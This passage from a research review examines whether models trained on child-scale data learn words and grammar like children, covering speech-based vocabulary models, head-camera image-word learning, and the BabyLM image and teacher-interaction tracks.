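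The researchers used a text-to-speech program to make new audio from the transcripts, because the original recordings contained echoes, background noise and overlapping voices. The program used eight adult female voices, one based on the child's mother. This removed the natural rhythm and melody of speech as well as the noise, and it made the speech sounds much easier to sort. The new audio contained little information about the conversation that wasn't in the transcript, so in that respect the study is close to an experiment on text alone, except that the model had to learn from sound instead of starting with written words.

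### Settings taken from the children

Raviv and colleagues interpret the match with each child as evidence that their models capture individual differences. But they used the child's own vocabulary to choose three of the model's settings:

| Setting | How they chose it |
|---|---|
| Parameter updates per hour of speech | So that about 100,000 updates would take place by the age at which the child understood 50 words |
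| When the decoder's learning rate rises | At the age at which the child understood about half the checklist |
| Number of daily rounds, including replay | Whichever of 25, 30, 35 or 40 best matched the child's curve |

The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model's parameters. The researchers timed its rise to the age at which a child knew half the words, which made the model much more likely to reach the halfway point at the same age. The close match to these ages, which ranged from about 12 to 22 months, is therefore weak evidence that differences in what the children heard explain differences in their progress.

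The steepness of the curves is a better test because no setting was chosen so directly to match it. On this test, the models matched the children only partly. They began learning words slightly late and then learned them somewhat faster than the children did. A learning rate that stays low and then rises could produce this pattern.

Choosing the settings using data from seven of the children and then predicting the eighth child's curve would be much more convincing. Still, the existing results show that a single model design with no built-in words can learn to predict the sounds of most early words from one household's speech, in roughly the time a child takes to understand them.

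### Whether the two studies conflict

Frank found that models' word learning doesn't speed up as children's does, while Raviv and colleagues found that their models' vocabularies grew at a similar pace to children's. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things.

| | Frank | Raviv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Words they say | Words they understand |
| Models | How gradually each word's surprisal falls | How many words pass a yes-or-no test |
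| Question | Does the same amount of experience teach more later on? | Does the number of words match at each age? |

As McMurray's argument shows, the number of words a learner knows can grow faster over time even if learning itself doesn't speed up. Raviv and colleagues also couldn't have detected the kind of learning that best illustrates Frank's claim. Under their criterion, a model that learned "ibex" perfectly after three exposures would still have to predict it successfully 15 times before the word counted as learned.

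Raviv and colleagues also built two kinds of acceleration into their models. First, daily speech increased from two to eight hours. If the increase was steady, the total speech heard grew by about half between 18 and 24 months, compared with a third at a constant rate. In Frank's formula, that would raise an exponent of 1 only to about 1.5. Second, the decoder's learning rate rose, so later speech changed the model more than the same speech would have earlier, which is equivalent to bigger drops in Frank's terms.

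The successful match therefore doesn't count against Frank's conclusion and may support it, since the models that kept pace with children had a kind of help that Frank's models lacked. To test how much that help mattered, researchers could train the same models with a constant learning rate and measure their exponents in Frank's way. If the exponents were still close to 1 but the vocabularies kept pace with the children's, then matching a child's vocabulary curve would not require accelerating returns.

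## Whether sight and conversation make models better language learners

Children can see what people are talking about, and they get answers when they speak. If this explains why they can learn from so little language, giving a model pictures or a conversation partner should reduce the amount of text it needs. So far, pictures have helped models learn the names of things, but neither pictures nor conversation has improved their grammar much.

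### Learning words from one child's camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on some of what a child saw and heard, but the model could not converse with anyone. The recordings came from a camera that an Australian boy called Sam sometimes wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video supplied 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances totalling about 225,000 words. At Frank's average rate, a child hears that many words in about twelve days.

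One part of the model turns a frame into a vector, and another turns an utterance into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words. Training has three steps:

1. The program takes a batch of frames, each with something a person said at that moment.
2. It measures how similar each frame's vector is to each utterance's vector.
3. It adjusts the model so that each frame becomes more similar to its own utterance and less similar to the others.

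Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, give a formula for the probability of matching a frame with the right utterance:

P(utterance i | frame i) = exp(vᵢ·uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ / τ)

Here v is a frame's vector, u is an utterance's vector, and their dot product measures how similar they are. The setting τ, which was 0.07 in this study, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose a frame showing a ball has a similarity of 0.30 to "You want the ball?", 0.20 to "Time for your bath" and 0.10 to "Look, a cat". The correct utterance then gets a probability of about 77 per cent, and training raises that probability.

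A single pair isn't enough to tell which word goes with which thing, since the frame may also show a carpet. Over many pairs, though, "ball" turns up mostly with frames that show a ball, while "want" turns up with all kinds of frames, so the vector for "ball" moves towards those of frames that show one.

Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures, much as psychologists test infants. On 22 common words, using frames from Sam's videos, it chose the right picture 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A version trained on randomly paired frames and utterances scored 26.7 per cent, so the model's success depended on matching utterances with frames from the same moments. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7 per cent on the same test. But on 64 kinds of object photographed against a white background,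 the model scored 34.7 per cent and CLIP scored 99.4.

Some of the model's mistakes were unlike a child's. Adults mostly said "hand" when Sam was playing with sand, so the model confused the two. In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, Lake points out that the words the model learned most easily are not the ones children learn fastest.

The study did not test verbs, grammar or learning from raw sound. Still frames show little of an action, and even video from a child's head can be unhelpful. Vong explains in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024) that when Sam runs, the camera is "just shaking up and down a lot". The main model could not have learned word order because it averages the words' vectors, which discards their order.

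Using transcripts may have hidden one advantage of sight. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, points out that a word sounds different each time someone says it and no universal cue marks where it begins. Some earlier models started learning more easily when they received simplified visual input along with speech. If a ball is usually in view when people say "ball", seeing it is a clue that these varying sounds are the same word. A model that receives written words doesn't need this clue.

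### More children and more video

Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with over 500 hours of video from Sam and two other children, using software to transcribe the speech. They trained separate models for each child and tested them on 41 nouns, using frames from videos that the models had not trained on. The best models scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent, so the original success was not limited to Sam.

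More data helped only modestly. A model trained on automatic transcripts of the original videos scored 56.9 per cent on the original 22 words. Adding the rest of Sam's videos, which brought the data to about 3.5 times the amount in the first study, raised the score to 63.2 per cent.

One reason may be that people at home often talk about things the camera can't see. Vong and Lake used CLIP to rate how well each frame matched its utterance, and between 4 and 8 per cent of the pairs passed their threshold for a good match. The threshold was only slightly above the average rating, so the exact percentages mean little. But the parents of the child whose model did worst often discussed things unrelated to the scene.

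Vong and Lake suggest that Sam's model did best because his recordings had the most well-matched pairs of images and utterances. But his recordings also had roughly 70 per cent more utterances than either of the other children's, and three children are too few to separate these explanations. A child can use a pointing finger or a parent's gaze to work out which remarks are about something in view, whereas the model treats every remark as a description of the image paired with it.

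### When pictures help

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, compared models trained with and without images. The text came from image captions on the web and ranged from 64,000 to 32 million words. One group of models received only the captions, a second received the captions with their images, and a third received each image with single words from its caption, which removed all information about how words occur together.

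With little data, the best models trained on images and single words came closer than text-only models to people's judgements of how related two words are. They were also better at predicting features, such as that apples are edible, but worse at identifying relations such as synonyms and opposites. On parts of speech, they barely beat a model that used only word frequency.

The advantage disappeared as the models were given more text. At 32 million words, close to what Frank estimates an average child has heard by age five, the text-only models did as well or better even on the two tests where images had helped.

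Images mainly helped with concrete words. On a test of verbs, the models trained on images and single words did worse than text-only models, probably because a photograph shows little of an action. The models trained on images and single words also related colour words differently from how people do, perhaps because they relied too much on how different the colours look.

The benefit may have faded partly because text eventually supplies much of the same information. But the models trained on images and single words still related words to one another differently from the text-only models, so the images had contributed something distinct. One model that received both images and full captions, of a design called GIT, related words almost exactly as a text-only model did, although it should have been able to combine the two sources.

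A model that predicts words has little to gain from an accompanying picture. After "A dog catching a red", a model that has read many captions can predict "frisbee" without the picture, and it doesn't need one to predict "of" or "the" either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* describes this as a general difficulty, since models often find shortcuts that use only one kind of input.

Using captions also makes it harder for this test to show a benefit from pictures. People write captions to say what is visible, so the text-only models still received descriptions of the missing images. Talk with toddlers contains fewer such descriptions, so pictures could help more there, at least when the talk is about something in view.

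### Whether pictures improve grammar

The 2024 BabyLM Challenge had a track for models trained on images and up to 100 million words of text. Half the words in the organizers' training set came from their usual sources, and the other half were captions for 2.9 million images. Three teams entered eight models, and none beat the organizers' best baseline overall.

The table gives percentages from *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*. In the picture test, Winoground, a model might get a picture of dirt on top of a light bulb and have to prefer the caption "dirt on top of a lightbulb" to "a lightbulb on top of dirt". Guessing would score 50 per cent.

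| Model | Training | Grammar (BLiMP) | Picture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTG-BERT baseline | Text | 69.2 | Not tested |
| Flamingo baseline | Text and images | 70.9 | 51.6 |
| Wake/Sleep | Text and images | 73.6 | 50.9 |
| GIT-1vd125 | Text and images | 66.5 | 57.8 |
| Flamingo-CL | Text and images | 60.1 | 50.8 |

The two baselines differ in design and training text, so their similar BLiMP scores don't show what the images contributed. The picture test is more informative. A picture could teach grammar by showing what a change in word order means, but in that test the models could hardly connect such changes to pictures.

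The 2025 round attracted one entry, which scored 26.7 on the vision tests, compared with 49.7 for the better baseline. Charpentier and colleagues report that another model, by Ganescu and colleagues, beat the baselines. It adjusts how much it relies on the image for each word. Ganescu and colleagues also argued that the ready-made image vectors the organizers supplied might have limited models' performance.

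*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* confirmed that models trained on images and text do worse than text-only models on grammar tests, although its own image-and-text models beat earlier BabyLM baselines. Taking a weighted average of the parameters of a text-only model and an image-and-text model reduced the problem. Images aren't necessarily the cause of the weaker grammar scores. Captions seldom contain questions or long chains of clauses, so a model has less chance to learn these patterns when captions make up much of its limited training text.

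### Learning from a teacher

In 2025, BabyLM added an interaction track in which a small "student" model could learn from a larger "teacher" model. The teacher could correct the student, score its writing or write new text in response, but could not reveal the probabilities behind its output. The student could receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and produce at most 100 million.

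Charpentier and colleagues trained their baseline over 20 rounds of the following steps:

1. The student, a model with the GPT-2 small design, receives part of a passage and continues it.
2. The teacher, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, revises the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant.
3. The student trains on the corrected passage and then learns to prefer the teacher's continuation to its own.

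The winning entry, by Martins and colleagues, used scores instead of corrections. The student continued a story, the teacher rated the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and training adjusted the student to get higher ratings.

In the table, "human-likeness" combines measures such as how well a model predicts reading times and the ages at which children learn words.

| Model | How it learned | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
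|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | Text only | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| Interaction baseline | Text and corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| Martins and colleagues' entry | Text and ratings | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mixed version | Text only | 62.7 | 24.2 |

The first two models are the fairest to compare because they share a design and a source of text. The one that received corrections did slightly worse on language tasks and slightly better on human-likeness. Using a better text-only design made far more difference than adding corrections. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary training on text.

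For 2026, the organizers merged the image and interaction tracks into the main competition. Choshen and colleagues explain that too few teams had entered those tracks and no interaction entry had beaten the models in the 100-million-word text track. Teams can still use images or a teacher, but their models now compete directly with text-only ones.

### Training on dialogue

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues trained a model on 10 million words of conversation from CHILDES, divided into three-turn exchanges. They tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to a child's real reply to a parent than to a random reply of the same length. They left out replies that repeated the parent's words because those would have been too easy to recognize.

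They then tried two kinds of further training. The first taught the model to prefer suitable replies to random ones. The suitable replies came from real children in one version and from Llama, imitating a child, in another. In the second kind, the model wrote its own replies and was rewarded according to one of four measures: how closely the words matched those of Llama's reply, how similar the meaning was to that of Llama's reply, how highly another language model rated the model's reply, or how probable that reply was according to Llama.

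| Model | BLiMP | Zorro | Choosing the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 56.1 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| Then preferring real children's replies | 55.6 | 64.8 | 68.4 |
| Then preferring Llama's replies | 55.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Then rewards, four versions | 55.1 to 56.4 | 62.5 to 65.2 | 60.6 to 63.7 |
| BabyLM interaction baseline | 72.2 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

The dialogue model was better than the BabyLM baseline at choosing replies and much worse at grammar. But the baseline had trained on a larger and more varied collection, so dialogue may not be the cause of the weaker grammar. It is fairer to compare the dialogue model before and after further training, and its score on BLiMP, a grammar test, never changed by as much as one percentage point. Real children's replies improved its conversational ability more than Llama's imitations did.

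Padovani and colleagues describe three related studies:

- **Stöpler and colleagues** rewarded a model for summarizing a passage well enough that another model could answer a question about it. The summaries changed, but scores on language tests did not improve.
- **Nikolaus and Fourtassi** rewarded utterances that a parent would be unlikely to ask a child to clarify. The model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but its scores on BLiMP and Zorro showed little or no consistent improvement.
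- **Ma and colleagues** let a model compare its attempts with those of a better-trained teacher, alternating this with ordinary training. It learned words better than a model that had only ordinary training.

Nikolaus and Fourtassi's result looks like a change in performance without a change in competence, since their model may have learned only to stick to safer sentences. Ma and colleagues had more success, but with words rather than grammar. They measured surprisal, which doesn't show whether a model knows what a word refers to.

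### Two readings of the modest gains

These results may mean that sight and conversation don't matter much for learning grammar. Blind children learn grammar on about the usual timetable, so sight can't be essential. A picture also seems unlikely to help with a rule like agreement, because the word "keys" already tells the learner that there is more than one, just as a photo of keys on a table would.

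The experiments may also not have tested grounding fairly. The models mostly saw photographs with captions, which is very different from watching somebody pour the milk while talking about it. They made little use of the pictures when the words were enough to make a prediction. Their teachers also gave them corrections and marks, whereas a child who says "gimme bear" sees whether someone hands over the bear. A reward for matching Llama's words could even penalize a good answer. If a parent suggests going to the park and Llama replies "Yes, can I bring my bike?", then "No, I'm tired" gets a low score.

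The best evidence for this second reading is Yedetore and Kim's finding that Transformers were more likely to learn structural rules when they were trained on the meanings of sentences as well as the sentences themselves. Information about meaning can therefore help with grammar if it reaches the model in a usable form. But a written-out meaning is much more exact than anything a child sees, so the finding doesn't show that sight would help as much.

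The evidence from blind children makes the first reading more convincing for sight. Whether conversation helps is still an open question, because the student models in the experiments with teachers were trained only to get a better score.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could train one network design several times on the same transcripts from children's homes, varying only the quality of the grounding, and then compare the models on rules such as the one for yes/no questions.

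| What the model gets besides the words | Grammar if grounding matters little | Grammar if present grounding is too poor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline | Baseline |
| Video from the wrong moments | No better | No better |
| Video from the right moments | No better | Slightly better |
| The same video, with the speaker's gaze and gestures marked | No better | Better |
| An exact description of who is doing what | No better | Best |

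The researchers would also have to check that the models had used the video, for instance by testing whether they can distinguish a picture of a dog chasing a cat from one of a cat chasing a dog. If a model failed this test, its results wouldn't show whether seeing events helps with grammar. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of text would show whether any benefit lasts, and whether learning speeds up as it does in Frank's data on children.

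To test whether conversation helps, researchers could have one model talk with a partner in a simulated room and get objects by asking for them. A second model would see the same view of the room and receive every word the partner said to the first, but nothing it said would have any effect. If the first model learned grammar from fewer words, the advantage would have to come from taking part in the conversation. If both learned at the same rate, even though the first had become good at getting what it asked for, that would be evidence that a learner can pick up grammar just as well by overhearing.
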